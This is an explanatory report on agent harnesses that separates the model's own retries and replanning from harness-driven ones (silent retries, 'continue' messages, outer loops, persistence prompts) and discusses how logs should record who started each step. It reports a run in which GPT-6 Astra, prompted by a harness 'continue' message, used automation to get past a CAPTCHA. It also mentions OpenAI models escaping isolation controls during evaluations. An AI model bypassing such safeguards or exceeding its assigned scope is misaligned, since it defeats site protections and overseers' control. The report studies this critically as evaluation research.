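# Model or harness: who does the retrying and replanning in language-model agents?

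## What is an agent harness, and which of its parts can look like persistence?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. The model alone turns one piece of text into another. It can write a command to download a file, but it cannot run the command and keeps no memory of having written it. The surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again until something ends the run. The harness is everything in an agent except the trained model, including prompts, tools, memory, and rules for repeating failed steps and for stopping. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands, which can run models from many vendors, are all harnesses.

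Some writers use a separate word, "scaffold", for what developers assemble before the model runs, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use "harness" for this material too, because the harness keeps rebuilding it during the run.

A log that records only tool calls and their results can make an agent look persistent and resourceful without showing whether the model or the harness kept it going. Suppose someone asks an agent to fetch a public dataset and plot one of its columns. The log shows nine downloads from the university server that hosts the file, all of which timed out, then a web search, a successful download of the same file from a mirror site, and the plot. The model may have written a new command after every timeout and then decided to search the web. Or the download tool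 may have automatically tried each call three times, so that the model proposed only three downloads. The model may even have written after the third that the server was down and the task impossible, and the harness may then have sent an automatic message to carry on. Or a developer may have added a line to the prompt months earlier recommending mirrors whenever a source is unreachable.

### The loop, and where the model sits in it

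*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model does the planning. The harness turns the model's output into an action and turns the outcome back into text. In the download example, the harness first combines the request, the descriptions of the available tools and any earlier messages into one input. The model outputs a proposal to call the download tool with a certain address. The harness checks whether it may run that call, runs it, waits, and receives a timeout. It appends the error to the input, and the model runs again on the longer text.

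The simplest version of this loop has no other rules. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes one, which UK AISI documents as a function that calls the model repeatedly until the model stops calling tools. With such a loop, nine downloads in the log mean that the model proposed nine downloads, provided the download tool itself does not repeat calls. The code does not start another step after the model stops. Most harnesses that people use contain much more.

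A formal picture helps in seeing where the additions go. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the agent as

$$\text{Agent} = H[M],$$

a harness $H$ wrapped around a model $M$, so that an experimenter can change either one and keep the other. They split the harness into six interfaces:

$$H = \langle \text{Observe}, \text{Context}, \text{Control}, \text{Act}, \text{Update}, \text{Govern} \rangle.$$

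The environment (here the internet and the file system) lies outside. At step $t$ it gives off a raw signal $x_t$, such as the server's silence. The harness also holds a running memory $\mu_t$ of summaries, notes and bookkeeping. Three things then happen in order:

$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

In the harness, Observe turns the raw signal into a readable observation $o_t$, and Context builds the model's input $c_t$ from the goal $g$, the observations so far and the memory. The model then samples an output $y_t$ from a distribution that depends only on $c_t$. The remaining parts also belong to the harness. Control handles further generation, retries, recovery, delegation to other agents, requests for input and stopping. Act turns a proposal into a real operation $a_t$, and Update saves what later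 steps may need. Govern enforces permissions and budgets and runs checks.

The model appears only once, in the last expression. Its proposal ($y_t$) is distinct from the agent's action ($a_t$), and one model call may lead to no actions or to several. A log of actions lists only $a_t$, whereas claims about the model's persistence concern $y_t$ given $c_t$.

The log also doesn't show what $c_t$ contained. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, explains that storing information and showing it to the model are separate processes, so material on disk may be missing from a later input. Similarly, when a long conversation threatens to exceed the input limit in Inspect's standard agent, the harness can shorten the version it sends to the model while keeping the complete history in the record. If a log records nine timeouts, the model's input may have included all,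 some or none of them.

Harnesses also differ in what Control does after an error. Of the four that Zhang and colleagues compared, Codex repeats the request when the model's proposed action is malformed, Pi restarts only after one narrow class of error, OpenCode has no outside fallback, and DeepAgents runs an extra finishing pass. Gertler and colleagues instead divide the harness into eight components, with the relevant functions spread among them. Planning and stopping fall under orchestration, retries and timeouts under the execution runtime, and standing instructions under what they call operational knowledge. Their running example is a research agent that retries failed page requests, resumes from saved notes, and stops at time or loop limits. The retrying and resuming could look like persistence to an observer.

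### Retry, replanning, persistence

A retry repeats the same action after a failure, such as running the same download command a second time. Replanning means choosing a different way to reach the goal because of what the failure showed, such as looking for a mirror when the server doesn't respond. Persistence means continuing to act toward the goal after a failure, whether by retrying or by replanning.

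A log of actions cannot show whether an agent changed course because of a failure, as the definition of replanning requires. An agent that goes to a mirror after nine timeouts may be responding to the timeouts. Its program may instead be working down a list of sources, or the model's output may vary at random between calls and have happened to pick the mirror on the tenth. Some cases are borderline. Repeating a download with a longer time limit is a retry if the program lengthens the limit on a fixed schedule, and a small piece of replanning if the model lengthened it after reading the error. All three terms describe the agent, $H[M]$. To tell whether the model or the harness did the retrying or replanning, one has to look at which of them started each step.

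### The parts that can produce it

Silent retries are the simplest case. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a component that by default retries a failed tool call up to twice, waiting about one second and then about two. By default, the model receives an error message only if all three attempts fail, and it can then try to recover. With these settings, the nine timeouts in the example would come from only three calls proposed by the model. If the second attempt of any call had worked, the model would have had no sign that the first one failed. This is intended, and the *ToolRetryMiddleware* page of Synaptic, a smaller framework, recommends the feature for automatic recovery "without surfacing errors to the model".

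Harnesses repeat model calls as well as tool calls. Strands Agents, another toolkit, by default repeats a rate-limited model call up to five times, with waits that double from 4 to 64 seconds. Claude Code, according to Anthropic, retries up to ten times after a temporary fault before it shows an error. These repeats deal with overloaded servers and are not evidence about the model. Inspect also has an optional setting that resends a request when a content filter has cut off the response, on the reasoning that a request near the filter's boundary may go through the next time. With that setting on, an agent may have declined twice before doing something, and the tool calls alone would not show the refusals.

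Continuation messages come later, when the model has stopped. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* page describes the standard agent in Inspect, which ends its run when the model calls a special submit tool. If the model produces text without calling any tool, the harness adds a message in the user's name that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and asks for a submission if the task is complete. This is sensible because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it, and a reminder fixes that. But the harness also sends the message to a model that stopped because the server was down and it had concluded that the job could not be done. The message offers a choice between continuing and submitting a final answer, and a report of being blocked fits neither very well. If the model then tries the download again, the retry looks in the log like the model's own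 persistence, even though the harness prompted it.

The same agent can also give the model several attempts at an answer, though the default is one. The harness scores each submission and lets the model continue if the answer is wrong. A model that had stopped at a wrong answer then resumes work because of this scoring, which would seldom be available outside a test.

An outer loop restarts the whole agent. The best-known example is the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons* and described by the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley in July 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* quotes his definition, "In its purest form, Ralph is a Bash loop", meaning a few words of shell script that launch a coding agent again each time it finishes. Geocodio (2026), a software company that adopted the method, says it works because every round begins with an empty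 context, so the model's input never fills up, and because progress is saved in files that the next round can read.

Here the model starts each round with no trace of the last except what the files hold. If the files hold nothing about the failure, the rounds are independent draws, and a change of route will eventually happen by chance. Let $p$ be the chance that a fresh round goes to the mirror and succeeds. The chance of at least one success in $n$ rounds is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 88% for $p = 0.1$ and $n = 20$. The average number of failures before the first success is $(1-p)/p$, which is nine for $p = 0.1$. The record would look much like the one in the example, with nine failures and then a new idea, even though no failure influenced what came after it. If earlier rounds leave notes such as "server down, try elsewhere", the calculation no longer applies, and the model can use the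 files to replan.

In a reflection step, the harness makes the model comment on a failure before the next attempt. The harness might ask the model to explain the last error and propose a different approach, and the model might answer that the server seems to be offline and that a mirror would be worth a try. The model came up with the mirror, but it did so because the harness asked for another approach. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several published methods of this kind, including Reflexion, which learns from feedback on the task, and Self-Refine, which revises an output repeatedly. The paper uses "replanning" in a different sense from this report. It distinguishes a "refresh", in which the harness queries the environment again and passes on the current state, from "replanning", in which the harness asks the agent to reconsider its next actions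 using information already in the input. Under the definition above, that request is a reflection step, and it leads to replanning only if the model then takes a different route because of the failure.

A planner module is a separate component, made of code or another model call, that writes or revises the plan. In the download example, it could be a short list (official server, mirror, web archive) from which the harness gives the model the next entry after each failure. Reid and colleagues count planning modules among the additions that developers build to improve a model's performance. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) shows how much of the apparent adaptation can come from the program. For a given kind of failure, its "recovery harness" applies a set of permitted interventions in a fixed order. The designers use development runs to assign a kind of failure to each family of tasks. A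 reader of the log would see one strategy replace another as each fails, though the designers set the order before testing began.

Telling an agent how to recover from a mistake is different from making the correction for it, and a careful evaluation separates the two. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, varies how much information the agent receives about an earlier mistake, up to a repair plan that describes a verified way to recover. It separately reports a control in which the harness makes the correction itself.

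A persistence instruction is text in the prompt, such as "keep going until the file is on disk, and do not stop to ask for help." No program code forces the model to take another step, and Gertler and colleagues note that standing instructions guide behaviour without guaranteeing compliance. This makes the instruction harder to classify than a silent retry. The model does issue the next command, but it may do so more because it readily follows instructions than because it is attached to the goal. The instruction is also easy to miss, since it appears only once, at the top of the prompt, and many logs leave out the system prompt.

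A harness's stopping rules limit how much persistence a run can show. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings used for six harnesses. OpenHands stopped at 500 steps and also ended a run if it detected repeated identical failing actions. Codex, Claude Code, PI and DeepSeek's own harness had no turn limit. A model that repeats a bad command will look stubborn under those four, but OpenHands will cut it off early, leaving no record of what it would have done next. openJiuwen allowed eight outer rounds, but it also sends "Continue working on the original task" when a round ends without a completion marker, so the same harness can both prolong and limit a run.

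*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) graded public evidence on eight recovery mechanisms, including undo and checkpoint systems, across 50 harnesses, runtimes and research systems. It found the mechanisms in practical use almost everywhere, but only 19 of 128 reports from real use described a full recovery.

### Why it matters who kept trying

People who want to know what a model is disposed to do pay special attention to how it responds to obstacles. If it keeps finding new routes to the same result instead of following a fixed procedure, that suggests a system with a fixed goal and flexible methods. Safety researchers care about this because a model that works around obstacles in pursuit of a harmless goal might also work around a safeguard. This inference is reasonable only if the flexibility came from the model. But an outer loop's condition can set the fixed goal, and a planner module's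 list can supply the different methods. Someone could then swap in a quite different model and see much the same pattern.

An episode at OpenAI shows how much a model and an agent built on it can differ. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company's models got past isolation controls and compromised outside systems. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI later built an evaluation to measure how often its models attack infrastructure outside the assigned scope. In preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could fall by more than 100-fold when the company used its production harness and system prompt instead of its research set-up. They caution that the figure comes from the developer and applies only to that evaluation. It also doesn't show whether the research harness encouraged the behaviour or the production harness suppressed a tendency the model already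 had. Either way, an estimate of the model's propensity that ignored the harness could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Adaptation and error recovery depend on both the harness and the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the harness and not the model, because the model remembers nothing between steps except what the harness puts in front of it. That premise is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. If a download times out, no model can react unless the harness passes on the error. The model then chooses whether to run the same command again or search for a mirror, and two models given the same error may choose differently. When Li and colleagues coded failures in matched runs of two harnesses, they found that the model had started 180 of the 192 responses without any prompting from the harness.

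## After a failure, who started the next step?

Li and colleagues counted 180 unprompted responses by identifying what started each important step in a run, which they call the step's initiator. When the model reads an error and acts on it with no further message from the harness, the step is model-initiated. When the model acts only after the harness sends it a message such as "continue", the step is prompted. Sometimes the harness does the work itself, with no new output from the model, as in a silent retry.

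The labels came out of a concern about training data. Developers often train models to imitate successful runs, which mix the model's work with the harness's. Li and colleagues think repairs that the model made unprompted are the clearest examples to learn from, while prompted decisions need the most care. This is a proposal, and they did not train a model on labelled runs. A simpler use of the labels is to show which steps to count when measuring how persistent a model is.

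### Where the 192 responses came from

The runs come from a large comparison of harnesses. Four harnesses that accept models from several vendors (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen) each ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Codex ran only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code ran only Claude Opus 5, which makes 22 pairings. Each pairing attempted 120 tasks from TUA-Bench, which tests general work in a terminal, 99 from ALE-CLI, which covers professional workflows, and 63 from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems. The 22 pairings on three benchmarks make up the paper's 66 configurations, and their attempts at all 282 tasks make up its 6,204 scored runs.

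On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. To see what the harnesses had done differently, Li and colleagues read pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task under two harnesses. For the main count they used ten pairs from Terminal-Bench 4, which all compared OpenHands with PI and together covered all five models. They marked every failure signal that the agent could have acted on, and what the agent did next. That gave 192 events, or nearly ten per run.

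About 94% of these were unprompted responses. Agents most often diagnosed the fault or patched whatever had failed, which fixed the problem in 116 of 133 cases. They changed strategy 16 times, and each change resolved the failure. They repeated a failed action only 11 times, seven of them in a single run. In runs that passed, agents responded to failures with diagnosis or repair more often than in runs that failed (81% against 56%) and repeated themselves less often (1% against 11%). This doesn't show that diagnosis made runs succeed, since a hard task could cause both more repetition and more failure.

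The 11 repetitions are retries. Changes of strategy plainly count as replanning, and they make up 8% of the responses. An agent that reads an error message and corrects the faulty line has also changed its action because of what the failure showed, and if such patches count as replanning too, the share rises to 78%. The model probably started most of the 16 changes of strategy itself, but the totals guarantee this for only four, because all 12 responses that the model did not start could have been changes of strategy.

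The 94% figure is a poor estimate of how often models in general act unprompted, for several reasons. The count includes an event only if a failure signal appeared. PI's documentation page *Settings*, from a version earlier than the one in the study, says that PI by default retries automatically after transient errors, up to three times. The count would probably miss failures that the harness repairs this way, so it leaves out much of what harnesses do by themselves. It also leaves out commands that hang forever, because they give the model nothing to respond to. None of the 192 events came from openJiuwen, the harness whose "continue" message matters in the case below. Li and colleagues read six further pairs comparing openJiuwen with PI, but only with Kimi K3.

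The sample is also small, with 192 events from 20 runs, and events within a run resemble one another, as the seven repetitions in one run show. The team counted each task once, scoring only the last attempt when an infrastructure fault had forced a rerun, and did not measure how much results vary from run to run. The harnesses differ in their tools, command time limits and handling of long inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any single component, which would take experiments that change one component at a time.

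The label "model-initiated" means only that no harness message came between the failure and the model's response. Every harness in the study kept its default system prompt, and the model's next step counts as model-initiated even if that prompt contains an instruction to keep going.

### The check that one agent got past

One TUA-Bench task led GPT-6 Astra to a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Li and colleagues ran the task under several harnesses, including openJiuwen, PI and DeepSeek Harness. Under these three, the model stopped at the CAPTCHA and asked the user to complete it. PI and DeepSeek Harness then ended the run, and the agent scored zero.

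The model's request for help had no completion marker, so openJiuwen sent its standard "continue" message. It sent the message twice, apparently because the model stopped again after the first. The model then installed extra software, used automation to get through the test and completed the task for full marks.

Such a message rarely had this effect. It was sent on nine of GPT-6 Astra's 120 TUA-Bench tasks, and the result differed from both PI's and DeepSeek Harness's on only one of them, the CAPTCHA task. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95% interval for one in nine runs from below 1% to nearly 50%.

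In the highest-scoring of the three runs, the agent responded to a prompt by deciding to bypass a safeguard against automation. In the two runs that scored zero, it handed over to a person, which the company deploying the agent may well prefer. Selecting training examples by score would keep the run that bypassed the safeguard. Li and colleagues conclude that score alone is a poor filter for such data and that a harness needs a way for the model to report that a step requires a person.

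### Going on and finding a route

In the openJiuwen run, the harness made the agent continue after the model had stopped, and the model devised the way past the obstacle. This division isn't visible from the actions alone, which look like those of a single agent that kept trying and found an ingenious solution.

The design of openJiuwen makes the division easy to see. In *openJiuwen* (2026), its developers at Huawei describe two nested loops. The inner one is the usual cycle of model calls and tool calls. Each time it finishes, the outer loop decides whether another round should start. For the harness's Goal Mode, which keeps a stated goal across rounds, the developers write this decision as a function $\Phi_t$ with the values continue, complete and blocked. With $g_t = 1$ when the run has hit a limit on attempts, time or resources, the run ends at the time

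$$T = \inf\{t : \Phi_t \neq \text{continue} \ \text{ or } \ g_t = 1\}.$$

The model determines what the agent tries before the run ends, while $\Phi_t$ and the limits belong to the harness. The two overlap in one setting of Goal Mode, which uses the model's own report of completion to compute $\Phi_t$. Still, an agent's persistence and the quality of its ideas can have different sources, and a change to $\Phi_t$ could alter how long the agent persists without any change to the model. In the CAPTCHA case, an evaluator that returned "blocked" when the model asked for human help would have ended the run, as PI and DeepSeek Harness did.

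Crediting the harness with the continuation requires showing that the run would have ended without its message. The PI and DeepSeek Harness runs are reasonable substitutes for a run without the message, though they also differ from openJiuwen in tools and prompts. Crediting the model with the route requires showing that nothing in its input supplied the method. The "continue" message contained no method, but it came right after the model had asked a person for help. A model could take it as the person's answer, meaning that no help was coming and it should manage alone. This reading would be most natural in harnesses that send the message in the user's name, as the standard agent in Inspect does. The model would still have invented the route, but it would have judged the route acceptable partly because of an instruction the user never gave.

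The model can also start the next step while the developer supplies the route. In the download example, a developer had added a line to the prompt recommending mirrors. A model that reads a timeout and goes straight to a mirror has continued without being told to, so the step is model-initiated, but the mirror was the developer's idea. If a planner module works down a fixed list of sources instead, the harness both starts the next step and determines the route.

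The three cases where GPT-6 Astra stopped are at least as informative about its dispositions as the one where it got through. Unprompted, it handed this check to a person each time. The openJiuwen run shows that it was able to pass the check and was willing to do so once a message told it to carry on. Both findings matter to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, and a single persistence score wouldn't distinguish them.

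### Nine attempts, relabelled

An invented log illustrates the effect of the labels on a whole run. An agent has to fetch a dataset from a university server. Its download tool repeats a call up to twice after a timeout but passes every other error straight back to the model. The harness sends "continue" whenever the model stops without declaring the task complete. An observer who counts downloads finds nine attempts, with a switch to a mirror site on the seventh and success on the ninth.

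| Attempt | What happened | Initiator | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model requests the file from the university server, which times out | Model | First try |
| 2, 3 | The tool repeats the request twice, and both time out | Harness | Silent retries |
| 4 | The model reads the error and issues the same command, which times out | Model | Unprompted retry |
| 5, 6 | The tool repeats the request twice, and both time out | Harness | Silent retries |
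| 7 | The model reads the error, finds a mirror and tries it; the mirror is busy | Model | Unprompted replanning |
| 8 | The model reports that the file is unavailable and stops; the harness sends "continue"; the model tries the mirror again, still busy | Model, after a harness message | Prompted retry |
| 9 | The model stops again; the harness sends "continue"; the model tries the mirror again and gets the file | Model, after a harness message | Prompted retry |

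The harness made four of the nine attempts without informing the model, and two more followed a "continue" message. The model made the other three on its own. The first started the task, so it was not a response to failure. Attempt 4 repeated a command that had just failed. Only attempt 7 was unprompted replanning, since it took a different route based on what earlier failures had shown.

The labels also change which denominator to use. The model received an error message four times, after attempts 3, 6, 7 and 8. It continued after the first two and stopped after the last two, so the sensible figure is two out of four for its unprompted persistence and one out of four for its replanning. Dividing by all eight attempts that followed a failure would make its persistence look low, at two out of eight, because the model never saw most of the failures. Someone comparing two models should divide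 by the number of errors each model saw. Otherwise, the model whose harness silently retries more often will appear less persistent.

In this log, the model came up with the idea of using the mirror, but the agent got the file only because the harness had twice sent "continue" after the model decided to stop. Without those messages, the run would have ended after attempt 7 with a truthful report of failure. The final score would not show either contribution.

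Attempt 7 counts as the model's replanning only if the timeouts were in its input and nothing in the prompt suggested mirrors. Even then, the model might have picked the mirror by chance, and only repeated runs from the same point could show how much the timeouts influenced the choice. It is also unclear how long a harness message should count as prompting the model's later steps, since the second "continue" stays in the input for everything the model does afterwards. If attempt 9 had failed and the model had then thought of a web archive, it would be a matter of judgement whether "continue" had prompted that idea. The simplest remedy is to record how many model outputs separate each step from the last harness message, and to report the results under both a strict and a loose reading of "prompted".

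### What the log has to keep

Many ordinary logs lack the information needed to build the table above. To distinguish attempts 2 and 3 from attempt 4, a log has to link each tool execution to the model output that proposed it, so that three downloads can be traced to one proposal. Where those links are missing, regular gaps between attempts suggest that a program started the retries. PI, for example, waits two, four and eight seconds by default.

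Retries can happen in several layers, and one record rarely covers them all. Pydantic's *Retries*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, distinguishes five layers at which an agent run may repeat something, each with its own limit. Repeated network requests to the model's provider add nothing to the message history, so anyone who reconstructs a run from its messages will miss them. Inspect's log is more complete at this layer. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, it has fields for the number of repeated requests behind each model call, the input messages and the raw call.

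To separate attempt 7 from attempts 8 and 9, the log has to show that the model stopped and that a program, not a person, told it to continue. This information is easily lost. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which describes how its Copilot command-line assistant works, has a table of who triggers each turn, in which the model decides when to stop. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, however, if the model stops without a completion signal, the program inserts a synthetic user message telling it to keep working and to try to resolve any error it has hit. The event that marks the end of the loop is not saved to disk. A careful reader could still infer the stop from a turn in which the model requested no tools, but would need to know that the next "user" message came from the software.

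A widely supported log format has a similar gap. *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, from the documentation for the benchmark-running system Harbor, gives each step one of three sources: system, user or agent. Attempts 4, 7, 8 and 9 would all be labelled "agent". The format allows extra fields at every level, so a developer could record the initiator there. According to the documentation, converting between ATIF and an agent's native format may omit system messages and agent-specific details. A persistence instruction or retry setting would appear in those places, so the original log is worth keeping.

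Judging where a route came from also requires the model's whole input at each step. For *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built an auditing tool called TRACE on top of PI. TRACE records the complete context before every model call, the request as the harness sent it to the provider, and every tool definition and tool call. With such a record, searching the input to attempt 7 for the word "mirror" would show whether the developer had already suggested one.

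Some research groups have begun to routinely record who or what initiated a step. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (2026) presents a harness for a kind of large-scale biological imaging experiment. The harness keeps a journal of important choices and marks each as automatic, an agent judgment or a researcher decision. The last category covers a person stepping in during a run, which the labels of Li and colleagues leave out. In particle physics, *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines the complete record of a run to include errors, retries and human interventions alongside prompts and tool calls. It recommends keeping the configuration and the reason the run ended, so that researchers can distinguish a scientific failure from an infrastructure fault.

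Li and colleagues have released their runs, and 6,067 of the 6,204 include the full conversation between model and tools. Other researchers could therefore label far more than 20 of them, including the openJiuwen runs in which the harness sent its messages. Some steps may be hard to assign, because the team converted the logs to a common format and truncated very long outputs.

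## How much do instructions to keep going change what an agent does?

Attempts 4 and 7 in the relabelled log would still count as the model's own if a developer had written "keep going until the file is on disk" at the top of the prompt. Finding out how much persistence comes from such a line requires running the same model with and without it. The companies that sell the models have run such tests and published a few of the results.

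### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, advises developers to put three reminders in every agent prompt. The first is a persistence instruction, "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". The second tells the model to look things up with its tools instead of guessing. The third, optional reminder asks for a written plan before each tool call and a reflection on the result afterwards. OpenAI reports that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real open-source software, by "close to 20%".

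OpenAI does not specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score. It also reports that its own harness for GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems. If the reminders brought the score to about that level, the starting score would be near 35% for an absolute gain, or near 46% for a relative gain, which is an improvement of about 9 points. OpenAI gives a separate figure of 4% for the planning reminder, with the same ambiguity, but no separate figure for the persistence instruction. Subtracting 4 from 20 would leave 16 for the other two reminders only if the effects add up, which the guide does not establish.

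The score counts solved problems, so it doesn't show what the agent did after a failure. OpenAI says the first reminder is meant to stop the model from handing control back to the user too early. No user replies in a benchmark, so a model that pauses after reading two files to ask whether to continue fails the task. Some of the gain may therefore come from problems where the agent had hit no obstacle and had only stopped to check in.

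Besides the three reminders, the full prompt behind OpenAI's best score includes the line "NEVER end your turn without having solved the problem" and an assurance, in capital letters, that the model can solve the problem without the internet. This assurance removes the model's best reason for reporting that it is blocked. OpenAI also instructs the model to retry if a patch does not apply correctly. Two other instructions call for replanning. If tests fail, the model should analyse the failures and revise the patch, and if something unexpected happens, it should revisit its assumptions. Someone who saw only the tool calls might attribute the persistence and method to the model itself, although OpenAI had asked for each of these behaviours in writing.

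### More eagerness or less, from the same model

With GPT-5, OpenAI began to publish prompt text for making the model either more or less persistent. In the *GPT-5 prompting guide*, the block for more persistence includes the sentence "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty" and an instruction not to ask people to confirm assumptions. The block for less persistence sets a maximum of two tool calls and allows the model to answer even if the answer might not be fully correct. OpenAI calls such permission an "escape hatch".

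In the download example, the logs produced under the two blocks would look like the work of different models. An agent with the first block has good reason to try a mirror after a timeout, while an agent that obeys the second would make two calls and then report what it had found.

GPT-5 also has a setting called reasoning effort, which developers send with each request. It controls how long the model reasons and how readily it calls tools, and OpenAI recommends raising it to get more persistence. The setting is separate from the prompt, so researchers comparing two models' persistence need to record both.

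An instruction that helps one model can make another perform worse. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had a line in its prompt asking the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. OpenAI reports that this worked well with older models, which needed encouragement, but was counterproductive with GPT-5, which often searched repeatedly on small tasks when its own knowledge was enough. Cursor softened the wording, and the repeated searches declined. A comparison of the old and new models under the original prompt would have made GPT-5 seem prone to needless searching, even though it was only following an instruction written for less thorough models.

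### What the guides for 2026 models advise

Advice for newer models moves away from detailed procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome, success criteria and constraints, then letting the model choose the path. Anthropic advises developers to give Claude Opus 5 the complete specification at the start and leave it to run. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut more than four fifths of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, Opus 5 and Fable 5 among them, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that much of the old text had become unnecessary for those models on those tests. But the figure covers the prompt as a whole, and the effect of any single line about continuing remains unknown.

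Instructions to keep going have remained in use while other prompt instructions have been cut. In 2025 Anthropic suggested a prompt for long tasks that included "Continue working systematically until you have completed this task", and its *Prompting best practices* now lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the points to watch with Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and persist.

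This description fits the three runs in which GPT-6 Astra handed a CAPTCHA to a person. For developers who want more autonomy, OpenAI offers prompt text with an instruction to "persist until the user's intended goal is complete", except where an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. Other passages contain instructions not to settle for a partial solution and not to introduce warnings, approval steps or safety checklists because of hypothetical risk. An agent with all these instructions in its prompt might have gone past the CAPTCHA without any "continue" message. That step would then have counted as model-initiated, even though the developer's prompt had already discouraged stopping.

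Anthropic describes a similar habit in Claude Fable 5.1. In long unattended jobs, the model sometimes announces its next step and ends its turn, or asks permission for something the original request already covered, so users have to reply "continue". Anthropic recommends two additions to the system prompt and reports that the first alone keeps most of the effect, but gives no figure. The first addition begins by telling the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions during the task, and Anthropic credits that sentence with much of the result. The sentence gives the model a reason to continue, since asking would be pointless, without ordering it to persist. A developer could also use the sentence in a product whose user is at the screen, where it would be false.

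The same block later explicitly orders the model to carry out the work it has promised, including "retrying after errors," and to end its turn only when the task is complete or when it is blocked on input that only the user can provide. The second condition is a narrow exit option that would cover a missing password better than a server that is down. Anthropic warns that the block can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, so it can also lead the model to work confidently on the wrong task.

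Instructions to keep going may also come from project files such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read for local rules but people may not think of as prompts. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in these files and strongly recommends auditing them. It also suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the line that made it pause or change direction. The answer is a useful lead, but the model may be wrong about why it acted as it did, so running the task again without the file is a better check.

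### The same models, with and without a warning about failure

None of these guides reports what a model does when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 270 simulated tools, such as weather lookups and flight bookings, and 400 tasks that each need several of them in sequence. Nine models attempted every task once without faults and once under each of four kinds of fault, with a limit of 25 steps.

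The faults differ in whether the model can see them and whether they last. A visible fault returns an error message, such as "service temporarily unavailable" or "tool not found". A hidden fault returns data in the right format with wrong content, such as a negative price or a booking that went through without a confirmation number. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so a retry fixes it. A permanent fault keeps the tool broken, so the agent has to find another route or stop. Because the designers chose the faulty response for each task in advance, every model received the same one under both prompts. In tasks with several possible routes, the fault affects whichever interchangeable tool the agent chooses first, so the agent cannot avoid it by luck.

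Zhu and colleagues ran the fault conditions under a standard prompt and again under a "failure-aware" one. Averaged over the four faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 21.94% with the standard prompt to 42.00% with the failure-aware one. GPT-5.5's rose from 31.19% to 43.56%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 26.38% to 46.25%, and MiniMax-M2.7's only from 19% to 22%.

Sonnet's results on visible temporary errors are the most striking. It succeeded in 49% of these runs with the standard prompt and 75.5% with the failure-aware prompt, close to the 77% it reached when nothing failed. Sonnet could recover from these errors by making the same call again, but under the standard prompt it often didn't.

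Zhu and colleagues conclude that current agents do not notice anomalies on their own and that prompting only partly fixes this. The claim about prompting is well supported for hidden faults. Even with the failure-aware prompt, Sonnet succeeded in only about a quarter of the runs with corrupted data. Whether agents notice anomalies on their own is harder to settle, because both prompts also forbid the model to replace a tool result with its own knowledge. A model that passes on an absurd exchange rate may have missed the absurdity, or it may have followed that rule too literally.

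It is unclear whether the failure-aware prompt was used in any of the runs without faults. Zhu and colleagues say they used it only in the fault conditions, but the caption of a results table implies that they also used it in the fault-free runs. Sonnet scored 77.00% in one set of fault-free runs and 76.25% in the other, and GPT-5.5 scored 70.00% and 71.50%. If the caption is right, these scores would suggest that the warning doesn't lower scores when the tools work. If the description is right, both sets used the same prompt and the differences show only chance variation. We then wouldn't know whether a standing warning about broken tools makes an agent slower or more suspicious in ordinary work.

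### What was in the failure-aware prompt

Both prompts in ToolMaze require the model to complete every sub-task and skip none, and the failure-aware prompt adds no line about keeping going. Comparing them therefore doesn't test persistence instructions. Zhu and colleagues instead added a warning that tools may fail, a note that different combinations of tools might accomplish a sub-task, and a list of what to check in each result. They also told the model to stop and report if no available tool or approach could accomplish a required step. A sample report of an aborted task refers to a tool that still returned corrupted data "after retry" and to the lack of alternatives.

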